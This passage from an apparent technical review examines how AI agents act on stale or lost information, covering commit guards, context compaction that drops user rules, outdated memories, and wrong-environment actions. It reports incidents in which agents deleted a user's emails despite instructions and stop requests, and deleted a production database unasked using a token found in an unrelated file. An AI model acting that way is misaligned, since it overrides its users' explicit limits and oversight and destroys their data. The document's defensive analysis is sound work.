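A faster model prevents only some of these failures. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) tested agents on screens that kept changing while the model was working. In one task, the agent had to click a notification within 4 seconds. It chose the right target every time but took 5.3 seconds, so it always failed. In another, the agent met the deadline for clicking a moving balloon but missed because it clicked where the balloon had been. When code updated the click to the balloon's latest position just before sending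 it, success rose from 0% to 100% with no change in response time.

Rerunning the model on fresh data can make things worse. In a balloon-clicking task, the original click hit a slow-moving balloon in all 100 trials, but rerunning the model led to a miss in all 100 because the balloon kept moving during the extra call. Rerunning worked in 99 of 100 trials when the balloon jumped once and then stayed still. A last-moment check therefore works best as fast code. The model has to decide again only if the action itself is no longer right, as in a trading task where the signal switched between buy and sell.

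### Two studies of agents

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) was the first study of this problem in agents. Lilienthal and Hong took 66 simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks that needed at least two tool calls, and judged by hand whether a later call relied on something an earlier call had read. It did in 56 tasks. That figure counts the tasks in which a change between the two calls could have caused harm, so it is not a failure rate.

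They tried three defenses with GPT-4o:

- Rewriting the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later reduced the number of risky plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls caught 25% of the risky cases in the benchmark's own call sequences and 14% in the agent's.
- Fusing two calls into one tool cut the average delay between them from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the messaging tasks.

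With all three in place, the share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%, and the delay fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The 12% seems low given the 55 risky plans in 66 tasks. One possible reason is that the combined test relied on the monitor, which missed most of the risky plans. The shorter delay is the clearer result, but a fused tool is fast because the model no longer reads the first result before the second call, so any judgment that depended on that result has to be in the tool's code.

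Jiang and colleagues tested ten open-source browser agents on nine constructed web pages and five real websites. While the agent was deciding, the page layout moved, a value such as a price changed, or something with a time limit expired. In one case, the user asked the agent to buy a ticket if it cost no more than $600, and the price rose from $500 to $700 before the agent clicked.

All ten agents failed at least one type of case, and seven failed all 14 cases. The other three handled layout changes because they selected a button by its identity on the page instead of its screen position. This didn't help when the price changed but the button stayed the same. The constructed pages changed on a schedule designed to expose the problem, so the results show what agents do when a change comes at a bad moment but don't measure how often that happens.

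The researchers then tried two defenses on one of the agents, running each case ten times. Prompting the agent to be careful about page updates made no measurable difference, and every case still failed. A program that recorded page changes while the model was working and canceled the action if it found any prevented the failure in all 14 cases. It added less than 0.05 seconds per step and left a gap of about 0.13 seconds between the last check and the click.

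This defense prevents the wrong action by canceling the step and alerting the user, so the intended action still isn't done. It ignores purely cosmetic changes, such as a new background color, but Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that a refreshed advertisement can cause a needless pause. They didn't measure how often that happens.

### Reminding the agent or showing it the current value

A prompt may fail because it doesn't tell the agent which fact to check, or because the agent doesn't check it. Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, separated these possibilities in two simulated office tasks. In one, an agent booked a clinic appointment, and the clinic changed the session's location after the agent had read it. In the other, an agent approved an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changed after the agent had read it. In both tasks, the agent could return to the original page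 and see the new value.

| Task and model | No extra information | Reminder with a link to the record | Current value shown before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | Not tested | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | Not tested | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 10 | Not tested | 5 of 10 |

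The clinic reminder named the session and linked to the right page, but Opus still succeeded only twice. In the insurance task, Opus reread the policy without any reminder. This may be because the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval, while the clinic instructions had no equivalent. The samples are small, but in the clinic task it was clearly safer to give the agent the current value than to ask it to look for it. Even then, the value can change again before the agent's request arrives.

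### Three commit guards

Code can close the remaining gap by attaching a condition to the change itself. A commit guard checks this condition at the commit, the moment the change takes effect, and blocks the change if the condition fails. For example, the harness sends "promote this snapshot if its version is still 17" instead of "promote this snapshot." The database checks the condition and makes the change in one step, so no other change to that record can happen in between.

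The approach comes from optimistic concurrency control, which H. T. Kung and John T. Robinson described in 1981. It lets database transactions run without locking one another out. Before a transaction commits, the database checks whether any data the transaction read has changed. If it has, the transaction starts again.

The choice of condition matters a great deal. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) uses snapshot promotion to compare three guards. The strictest blocks the action if anything in the system has changed, and a narrower one, only if the record's version number has changed. The third ignores version numbers and rechecks the facts that make promotion safe: the snapshot has passed validation, its data are intact, policy allows promotion, and nobody has already promoted it.

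| Change after the agent reads version 17 | Any change anywhere | Record's version | Facts that make it safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation fails, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| An audit field is updated, version becomes 18 | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Someone adds a monitoring note elsewhere, version stays 17 | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The version guard detects only that 17 has become 18, so it can't distinguish between the top two rows and has to refuse in both cases. The checker that detected only whether any runs were left had to refuse in both of its cases for the same reason.

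### How often the guards stop safe work

Zheng and colleagues published a test called ShiftGuard in September 2026 and extended it in November. It covers 16 operations, such as restarting a job, deleting an unused file and granting someone a role. Each harmful change has a harmless counterpart, so a guard can't score well by blocking everything or nothing.

Three small models, Qwen3-4B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma4-8B, each proposed 1,152 actions. The researchers saved these 3,456 proposals and replayed each one under every guard, so any difference in outcome comes from the guard and not from a model choosing differently. In the simulator, 39.3% of the decisions led to an unsafe change without a guard, and none did with any of the three guards.

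The researchers then implemented the operations in PostgreSQL, a widely used database. A script proposed the correct action for the state it had read, and another program changed the data at the worst possible moment. The researchers tested each method on 1,600 harmful changes, 1,600 harmless ones and 320 trials with no change.

| Method | Unsafe writes after harmful changes | Safe writes blocked after harmless changes | Median time |
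|---|---|---|---|
| Write with no check | 1,600 of 1,600 | 0 of 1,600 | 0.22 ms |
| Check, then write as a separate step | 1,600 of 1,600 | 0 of 1,600 | 0.30 ms |
| Block on any change anywhere | 0 of 1,600 | 1,600 of 1,600 (100%) | 0.13 ms |
| Block if the record's version changed | 0 of 1,600 | 1,280 of 1,600 (80%) | 0.10 ms |
| Recheck the facts | 0 of 1,600 | 0 of 1,600 | 0.19 ms |

The 80% figure depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose. Of the 1,600 harmless changes, 1,280 updated the record's version, and the version guard blocked the action every time. The other 320 affected only monitoring data, and the guard blocked none of those actions. It would block far fewer safe actions in a system where harmless edits rarely touch the record. All the guards took well under a millisecond, while the model needs seconds, so speed is no reason to prefer one guard over another.

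A check in a separate step failed every time because the test placed the change between the check and the write, which rarely happens by chance. In another test, up to 16 programs changed records at random times while the agents paused for up to 0.3 seconds. Without a check, writes were unsafe in 66.0% of attempts in one busy setting. With a separate check just before the write, they were unsafe in at most 0.2% of attempts in any setting. A late check therefore removes most of the risk, as it did for the browser agent, and a condition inside the write removes the rest for the facts it covers.

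When harmless changes are frequent, a strict guard can stop nearly all work. In the busiest setting, with 70% of the other programs' changes harmless, 77.8% of attempts ended safely with the guard that rechecked the facts, compared with 33.5% with the version guard and 3.5% with the guard that blocked on any change.

### Who supplies the version number

A version guard compares the current version with the one the agent read. The harness can record the earlier version number when the tool response arrives, or ask the model to include it in its proposal. In the replay of the 3,456 proposals, the guard allowed unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when the model supplied the number and in none when the harness recorded it.

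A version number written by the model is weaker because an error in it can defeat the check. Suppose the agent read version 17 but wrote 18 in its proposal. Validation then fails, which moves the record to version 18. The guard compares 18 with 18, finds no change and promotes the faulty snapshot.

All of the unsafe writes in that replay came from Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it wrote a different version number from the one it had seen. The other two models usually copied the number correctly. In a later run with larger models, Gemma4-31B still allowed unsafe writes in 0.1% of decisions and Qwen3.5-27B in 1.1%. A better model makes the problem rarer, but the harness already has the right number, so the model doesn't have to repeat it.

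The harness also has to keep the version number with the facts that justified the action. If it fetched the latest version just before writing, without rechecking anything else, the two numbers would nearly always match and the guard would block almost nothing. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, therefore require the version sent with a change to come from the same reading as the values the harness checked.

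### Conditions missing from the list

The guard that rechecks facts looks best in the PostgreSQL results, but those trials involved only dangers that its conditions covered. Zheng and colleagues also tested five dangers that the conditions did not cover, with 20 trials each, and the guard allowed the unsafe action every time.

| Change after the agent's reading | Recheck the listed facts | Block if the version changed |
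|---|---|---|
| The approval for granting a role expires | Allows | Blocks |
| Someone promotes a newer snapshot | Allows | Blocks |
| Another replacement of the same credential begins | Allows | Blocks |
| Another job starts to use a file that the agent is about to delete | Allows | Allows |
| The quota for extra computing capacity runs out | Allows | Allows |

This 100% failure rate follows from the test's design, since the researchers picked dangers that the list left out. For promotion, the list included a check for whether this snapshot had been promoted but not for whether a newer one had, so the guard checked every condition correctly and still replaced new data with old.

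The version guard caught three of the five changes because they were made to the record itself. It needs no list of dangers, so it can catch one that nobody thought of. It missed the other two changes because they were stored in separate tables and left the record's version unchanged. The guard meant to block on any change also missed them, because its counter didn't cover those tables.

Leaving out a condition the designer does know about has equally direct effects. When Zheng and colleagues removed the policy condition, every harmful policy change got through. Reading the policy from an outdated copy was just as bad. Removing the data integrity check did no harm in this test, but only because another condition happened to catch the same cases.

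Lyu and colleagues got a similar result when they removed links between facts and the actions that depend on them. With 1%, 5% and 10% of the critical links missing, their system allowed 0.95%, 5.05% and 9.97% of unsafe actions. Almost every missing link led to an error because the system had no other check to catch it.

A freshness check can block a safe action because the record changed in a way that doesn't matter, and a condition check can miss a problem that isn't on its list. The better choice depends on how much harm each mistake would do. A needless block does little harm if the agent can reread the record and try again, which usually works when the record seldom changes. If the record changes often, the next attempt may be blocked for the same reason. A harness could use both checks and let an action proceed when the listed conditions hold and the version is unchanged. If the conditions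 hold but the version has changed, it could allow an action that is easy to undo and require a fresh reading before a deletion.

### Facts stored in other records

Many actions depend on something outside the record they change. Lyu and colleagues describe an agent that proposes an £80 refund when its limit is £100, then waits for approval. The refund is still valid if the customer's display name changes or the limit drops to £90 in the meantime, but not if the limit drops to £50 or another worker issues the refund first.

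In 210,000 simulated runs, a rule that triggered replanning after any version change did so after all 84,000 safe changes. Rechecking only the facts behind each decision avoided this unnecessary replanning and allowed no invalid action. The runs repeated 15 situations, and the researchers wrote the conditions themselves, so the test confirms that the method works as designed but doesn't show whether a developer at a real company would list the right conditions.

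The refund limit is stored with the company's policy, not with the order. When the guard checked only the order's version, it allowed the refund in all 100 trials after the limit had dropped too low to permit it. When the same write also checked the policy's version, it rejected the refund in all 100. This works only if the database making the change can check both records. If the policy is in another company's service, some gap remains between the check and the write unless that service can reserve the permission or issue a token that the write can verify.

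Two actions can also conflict when they change different records. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, give the example of a team that has spent 9 of its 10 credits for the day. Two agents each check the budget and transfer 1 credit from different accounts. Each transfer is valid alone, but together they bring spending to 11. A guard on each account's version would not catch this because neither agent touched the other's account, so the check has to cover the team's total.

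Human approval makes such conflicts more likely because other agents can spend the budget while a person is deciding. The system can reserve the credit when it asks for approval or check the budget again afterward. It could also lock everything until the person answers, but Peng and Wu point out that this would hold up unrelated work.

Adding the missing condition isn't always enough. Zheng and colleagues added a check to the deletion for cases where another job starts using a file just before the agent deletes it. The check worked when the other job had already recorded its use, but failed in all 100 trials when the two operations overlapped, because the deletion checked an earlier view of the database. The check worked in both situations once the job and the deletion each had to lock the file's record before proceeding. The lock added about 0.2 milliseconds, but every program that can start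 using a file has to lock the record first.

### What the agent does after a block

A blocked agent may try again. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,839 blocked actions that had become unsafe, and varied the message that four small models received.

| Message after the block | Share of blocks after which the model proposed the unsafe action again |
|---|---|
| The version changed, with a record from a copy that may be out of date | 48.2% |
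| The version changed, with the current record | 26.6% |
| A required condition failed, with the current record | 5.2% |
| The name of the failed condition and its current value | 1.6% |

The guard still checks these proposals before they reach the database, so a repeated attempt isn't itself an unsafe write. But a danger missing from the guard's list could get through on any attempt. The figures show another disadvantage of checking only the version. The agent can learn from such a check that something changed, but not which condition failed.

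## What summaries, memories and reports from other agents leave out

A commit guard can recheck a fact in a database, but some facts that determine whether an action is valid exist only in the agent's conversation. If a user writes "delete nothing until I confirm" and the harness later shortens the conversation, that instruction may disappear. Stored memories and reports from other agents carry a similar risk because they give the agent a few sentences instead of the original material.

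### How compaction can drop a rule and keep the task

Compaction starts when the history reaches a set length, usually a fraction of the context window. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a trigger of 100,000 tokens, about 80% of a 128,000-token window. Some harnesses compact much earlier, and *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites reports of triggers at 5,000 to 20,000 tokens. One reason, according to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), is "context rot," the decline in a model's performance as its input grows.

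The harness then sends the older messages to a language model, either the agent's own or a different one, and prompts it for a summary that will let the work continue. The agent's model no longer receives anything the summary omits, so the summarizing model has to predict what later steps will need. It tends to keep the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, and may omit standing rules because they are none of these.

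| In the conversation | In the summary |
|---|---|
| "Go through my inbox and suggest what to delete." | Goal: clean up the inbox |
| "Delete nothing until I confirm." | Nothing |
| The agent reads 900 emails and finds 340 promotions | 340 promotional emails found, with their IDs |
| The agent is about to show the user the list | Next step: delete the promotional emails |

Suppose the user's next message is "continue." The summary is equally consistent with a user who wants to approve every deletion and one who doesn't. The agent could safely ask first in either case, but nothing in the summary gives it a reason to.

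### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described a failure of this kind on X (posts reproduced in Willison, 2026). She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people run on their own computers and control through messaging apps. She had asked it to "check this inbox too and suggest what you would archive or delete," and told it not to act until she told it to.

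A screenshot from Meta's safety director shows her OpenClaw agent running commands to delete every email older than February 15 that wasn't on a list to keep. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she told it three times to stop, and it carried on. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she hurried to the computer it was running on and shut it down. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

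Yue said the same request had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost the instruction. Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she called it a "rookie mistake."

The evidence for the cause is Yue's own account, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes the explanation to her. The quoted posts don't include the summary, which would show whether the instruction was missing. When another user suggested that instructions to be proactive had contributed, Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find but might have missed something, and that she hadn't figured that part out yet. The lost instruction also doesn't by itself explain why the agent continued after new messages told it to stop. Those messages may not have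 reached the model while it was running commands, but the posts don't show whether they did.

### How often summaries lose constraints

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with a different model, gpt-oss-120b, and a compaction prompt chosen to match the incident. The agent had to review an inbox, suggest deletions and wait for permission. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue, and in 30 sessions it deleted emails without permission.

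The summary left out the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It deleted emails in 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary kept the rule. Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. Some deletions may have remained because a summary can also change the task. In one session, the summary turned "suggest deletions" into a plan to delete promotional and spam emails.

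The researchers then inserted 15 different constraints, one at a time, into long histories of chats, tool use and web research. On average, the compaction methods kept only 17% of them. In the tool-use histories, the better summaries kept about 90% of constraints at 10,000 tokens, but far fewer as the histories approached 100,000. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summary prompt and from 24% to 38% with another, so most constraints were still lost even when emphasized.

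The chat histories may exaggerate the problem, because each joins about 128 separate conversations and a summarizer could reasonably assume that an early rule no longer applied. But the research histories are single unbroken tasks, and gpt-oss-120b kept only 8.4% of constraints in them even when it had produced the history itself. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests.

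Chen measured what agents do after such a loss. In nine tasks, a rule prohibited an action that a later request called for, such as emailing someone outside the company. Seven models never broke the rule when they had the full history. After compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. When there was no rule, they took the action in 47% of runs. Chen examined 81 runs more closely. Agents never broke the rule in the 18 runs where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 40% of the 63 runs where the summary left it out.

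Chen also had three models write summaries for one another, ran each combination 15 times, and measured how often the agent broke a rule.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main test largely because its own summaries were good. A company that tested only the acting model and later switched to a cheaper summarizer could get a very different result. Most of the difference comes from missing information. GLM broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen gave it a summary without the rule, and 0% of the time when Chen added the rule back to the same summary.

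Compaction puts a company's own rules most at risk. It raised violations of these rules by 50 percentage points, but violations of general safety norms, such as not revealing private data, by only 6, because models often refuse requests to break those norms anyway. Violations did not increase when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness did not compact. They rose by 50 points when a user had stated the rule and by 33 when it came from a tool's output. Chen deliberately used short summaries, which made losses more likely. Summaries of 300 words kept the rule 88% of the time, compared with 23% for 15-word summaries.

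Both studies largely fixed the problem by keeping rules outside the summary. Chen's harness added the exact rule back after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations returned to 0%. That harness did not have to identify which text was the rule. Wang and colleagues used a small model to find constraints in the user's messages and list them separately, which preserved more than 90% of them. Because the model reads only the user's messages, it would miss a legal hold that the agent found in a retention policy.

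### Memories that outlive the facts they record

After the inbox incident, OpenClaw's agent apologized and reported that it had saved the approval rule to its memory, according to Windows Central. A note on disk remains available after a conversation is compacted, but it can become outdated if the fact it records changes.

Suppose an agent notes in January that nobody uses the company's test snapshots. In March, a team starts restoring one of them every week. Nothing connects the note to the snapshot, so the note is still unchanged when the agent finds it in June while looking for ways to save money. An agent may act on a tool response seconds after reading it, but here it would be acting on something it read five months earlier.

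Saving a correction doesn't remove the old note. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) collected 892 facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for, and stored each version as a separate statement. In tests on 468 of them, an ordinary embedding search for the current fact returned an outdated version first 53% of the time. Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time, but the old one usually remained in the results.

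An outdated statement in the retrieved results can lower a model's accuracy even when the current one comes first. Murshed compared two memory methods that returned the same top statement for every question and differed only in what came after it. When a model read the results without dates, its accuracy differed by 65.6 points between the two methods. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models the current statement and three unrelated ones, then replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version. They told the models in the prompt that later statements replace earlier ones. Accuracy on 74 questions fell from 100% to 44.6% for a small Qwen2.5 model and to 87.8% for a larger Qwen3 model. The "current" facts were invented, and many of the outdated ones were true in the real world, so the models may have been relying on their training as much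 as on the outdated statement.

Overwriting the old version avoids this competition, but the software must recognize that two notes describe the same fact. In Murshed's tests, a method that matched full names returned the current fact 97.2% of the time. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for Marcelo Ebrard, the rate fell to 16.9%. A wrong match also destroys a note that may still be true.

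A note's date can also mislead an agent. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested small Qwen3 models on tasks such as booking a meeting when the calendar shows Room B and an old note gives Room A. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, never followed a plain, old note. In the two settings where the note looked most recent and trustworthy, the model followed it 94% and 100% of the time. Dating the note one day after the calendar entry produced most of the effect of recency. A memory system could accidentally cause this if it dated notes by when it last saved them instead of when someone last confirmed the fact.

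### The STALE benchmark

Often a memory goes out of date without any later statement contradicting it, and the agent has to infer that it no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 400 scenarios. In one, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The test places both conversations among unrelated ones, up to 150,000 tokens in all, and asks three questions about each scenario. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 55.2% of the questions correctly.

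| Question | Correct when the same fact changed | Correct when a related fact changed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the user still commute by bike? | 92% | 69% |
| Since the user rides every day, can you plan the bike's maintenance? | 30% | 14% |
| Can you suggest a commute plan for this week? | 71% | 55% |

The broken leg belongs in the last column, because an injury changes the commute only indirectly. A user who once lived in Seattle and is now setting up utilities in Portland belongs in the middle column. The second question was hardest because it assumes the old fact is still true. Requests to agents often contain such assumptions, as in "delete the unused test snapshots."

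Gemini had both conversations in its context, so its mistakes came from misusing information it had. Memory systems can also lose information, but retrieval wasn't the main problem for LightMem, the best existing memory system in the test. It retrieved the new evidence for 68% to 78% of questions, depending on the type, but even when it did, 56% to 99% of the answers were wrong. When new evidence arrived, LightMem often found the old memory in its search but marked only 3.3% of those old memories for an update.

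Chao and colleagues built CUPMEM, which checks whether older notes still hold whenever it saves new information. It raised GPT-4o mini's score from 8.7% to 68.0%, with most of the gain coming from the first two kinds of question. On practical requests like the commute plan, CUPMEM scored only 32% and 43%, well below Gemini. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better. Some of the expected inferences are also debatable. One example treats a scorpion in a user's boot as evidence that the user has left Portland, but the user could be traveling, so an agent would do better to ask before acting on that memory.

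Agents also make the opposite mistake of failing to use correct information from memory. In the hardest tasks of *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), an agent's memory system supplied the correct, latest value in 55 episodes, and the agent did not act on it in 25 of them.

### Reports between agents and a shared budget

Agents that work in teams often exchange short reports. For example, one agent searches a set of files, and a second acts on its findings without seeing the files. The report can leave out how far the search went, just as a compaction summary can, and it can go out of date like a memory. *Global Coherence* gives the example of agents that design, price and order a steel beam. If the design changes after the pricing agent has sent its quote, an order based on that quote will be for a beam that is no longer in the design. Adding a lead agent doesn't solve these problems if the lead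 sees only the others' summaries.

A team of agents can also break a shared limit even when each agent follows its own instructions. Heng tested this in *Global Coherence* with a planner, an executor and a verifier, all using gpt-6-sol. The three were allowed 20 commands in total.

| How the team handled the limit | Runs over the limit | Commands used |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teamwork | 5 of 5 | 57 to 72 |
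| The agents could see a live count | 4 of 5 | Median of 29 |
| The harness refused the 21st command | 0 of 5 | Exactly 20 in every run |

The live count helped a great deal, since the median without it was 70. But four teams still exceeded the limit when they could see the count, so missing information doesn't explain those overruns. Refusing extra commands didn't reduce the teams' average progress on the task. Giving the executor 14 commands and the verifier 6 also kept all five runs within the limit, and it requires no shared count.

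The study covers one model and one task, with five runs per arrangement, so its exact rates mean little. In an earlier attempt, enforcement failed because the harness counted entries in the task's own ledger instead of commands. Teams used between 22 and 67 commands, and the guard made no difference.

### When less information works better

Compression can also help an agent. In *State Design Matters*, Wong, Plaat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on puzzles and simple navigation games, replacing the full history with a summary of at most 25 tokens. This often improved performance by removing distractions, although the effect varied with the task and the model. It worked best when a few facts, such as where the agent was and whether it had picked up a message, described the situation and the summary recorded them accurately.

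These summaries were safer than ordinary compaction because the rules of the game, the current observation and the list of possible actions stayed outside them. The summarizing model also received the full history at every step, so it could restore a fact it had left out earlier. In ordinary compaction, each new summary starts from the last one, so an omission usually becomes permanent.

Chittepu, Addanki and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents*, went further and discarded the raw history. They searched for short programs that update a compact record after every step, and kept those that let a particular agent succeed about as often as it did with the full history. The records cut the agent's input by up to 71% in simulated household tasks and 57% in simulated science experiments. The agent succeeded 1.7 percentage points more often with the records,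 a difference small enough to be chance. A developer can also read the program to see what it discards.

The task instruction again stayed outside the compressed record. Task success was the measure of a good record, but it can miss a broken rule. If success meant a tidy inbox, a record could drop "delete nothing until I confirm" and still score perfectly. An inbox test would need to count unauthorized deletions as failures and include both users who give permission and users who don't.

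In *Probing an Embodied LLM*, Zenkri and Brock (2026) tested a robot that had to open a mechanical puzzle with four moving parts. They gave OpenAI's o1 either camera images or an exact description of each part's position. The model solved 80% of trials either way, but it reached that rate in 11 steps with ordinary images and 15 with the exact description. In a simulation with GPT-4o, reporting the wrong outcome for 40% of actions surprisingly raised the success rate from 23% to about 66%, apparently by breaking the model out of repeated sequences of moves.

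This evidence concerns how those two older models used information, and it comes from ten trials per condition with the robot. The exact description was sufficient, because a simple strategy modeled on human behavior used it to solve every trial. Random errors can also be useful in a puzzle where a wrong move wastes one step, but an agent that deletes emails doesn't have that room for error.

Compression is safe if it keeps the facts that change which actions are valid, and a summary's length is a poor guide to whether it does. "Suggest deletions only; user must confirm; 340 promotions listed in file" is shorter than the summary in the inbox example, but it keeps the rule that the user must confirm deletions. Saving the full conversation to a file helps with details the agent knows it lacks, such as an email's ID, but much less with a forgotten rule, because the agent has no reason to look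 for it.

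## Acting on the wrong resource or environment

An agent with a complete, current and accurate record can still do damage if the record describes one resource and the action changes another. A version check may not prevent this. If an agent confuses two storage volumes, the wrong one may not have changed since it was last read, so the check passes and the agent deletes it.

The most damaging confusion is between environments. Production is the copy of a system that customers use, and staging is another copy for trying out changes. Engineers make the two as alike as they can so that tests are realistic, which also makes them easy to mix up.

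### How text stands for a resource

A tool call contains text that stands for a resource, such as a disk or a database, and the service or the computer's settings determine which resource that text refers to.

An identifier, such as a volume ID, specifies exactly one resource but usually doesn't show what that resource contains. In April 2026, a customer of the cloud-hosting company Railway had two volumes attached at the same location in one database service, which stopped the database from starting. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) explains that the customer tried to fix the conflict by deleting one volume and picked the one with the production data. The ID was valid, and Railway deleted the volume named in the request.

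When a command refers to a database through a setting, its text doesn't show which database it will reach. `$DATABASE_URL`, a common name for the setting that holds a database's address, can point to a test database on one computer and production on another. The address can also end up in the wrong field. Before version 8, the database tool Prisma used a scratch copy called a shadow database, which it wiped at the start of every run (Madden, 2026, *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*). In *Production Postgres tables missing after Prisma shadow DB command*, a Railway customer, bushmasterhtps, reported that the application's tables were gone after someone accidentally gave production's `$DATABASE_URL` as the shadow database. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent, but an agent reading the same command would have seen only the name of the setting.

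A service can check what an access token or other credential permits, but not why someone created it. Railway's *Public API* lists an account token for everything the user can reach, a workspace token for one workspace, and a project token for one environment in a project. The page describes no way to limit these tokens to certain operations, so a token that someone created to manage web addresses may also let an agent delete disks.

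### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes the software that car-rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On Friday, April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its production database. The agent was the coding program Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the database was on Railway. The company's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

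1. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found that a credential didn't match.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom web domains.
4. It sent Railway one request, `volumeDelete`, with the ID of a volume.
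5. Railway deleted the production volume without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. Railway's *Backups* warns that "wiping a volume deletes all backups." PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Railway employee Mahmoud Abdelwahab, explains that the company also keeps off-site backups for disasters. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. Abdelwahab also wrote that PocketOS had all its data back. Reports that three months of data were permanently lost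 therefore describe the situation on Saturday, before the recovery was announced.

Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) misdates the deletion to "Friday, April 25." April 25 was a Saturday, and Crane's post from that day puts the deletion on the previous afternoon. Jacobs writes in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that Cursor "was allowed to operate with production-level access." ACS's *Gone in 9 seconds* quotes Crane's reply to this criticism: "Didn't give it access, it found it." Both descriptions can be true, because nobody assigned the token to the agent, but it was in a file the agent could read, and Railway accepted it.

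Railway already offered narrower tokens in October 2025, so Crane is only partly right that its tokens are all "effectively root," meaning that they permit everything. Abdelwahab confirms that the token involved had account-wide access and concedes that the process for creating tokens didn't make the right choice obvious. A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. But if the domains belonged to the production website, PocketOS would have needed a production token to manage them, and even the narrowest production token on Railway's list would probably have permitted the deletion.

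### What the PocketOS agent could have known

The deletion request gave a volume ID but no environment, so it didn't show that the target was production. The agent also had little reason to expect a difference between Railway's dashboard, where a deletion could be undone for 48 hours, and its API, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the API after the incident.

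The agent could have asked Crane or checked its target first. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* describes one query that lists a project's volumes and another that gives the details of a "volume instance," a volume in a specific environment. It also warns that deleting a volume permanently removes it and all its data.

The agent may have mistaken the production volume's ID for that of a staging volume, or it may have known that both environments used the volume and expected the deletion to affect only staging. Railway's terminology makes the second mistake plausible, because a volume instance belongs to one environment but the deletion applies to the whole volume. Looking up the ID would have caught the first mistake, but to avoid the second, the agent also had to know which environments the command would affect. A log of where the agent got the ID might show which mistake it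 made, but Crane and Railway published only the deletion request.

Better information would have fixed only part of the problem. Even if the volume had held only test data, the agent would still have deleted it without being asked and taken a token meant for something else. It had the relevant facts when it made both choices.

### The DataTalks.Club deletion

In the PocketOS case, an ID pointed to something the agent apparently didn't expect. Two months earlier, a file changed what a command referred to, and Claude Code deleted the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community offering free data and machine learning courses. The platform held two and a half years of students' homework and projects.

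The file belonged to Terraform, a program that creates, changes and deletes cloud resources to match a written configuration. The configuration might describe a server called `foo`, which AWS identifies only by an ID such as `i-abcd1234`. HashiCorp's *Purpose of Terraform State* explains that Terraform stores the link between `foo` and that ID in a state file. This file is only a record of the system, and it can be out of date or missing. HashiCorp's *State* describes how Terraform updates the record from the real infrastructure before each operation. But Terraform can look up only the resources that the file lists, so an empty file stays empty even when resources are running.

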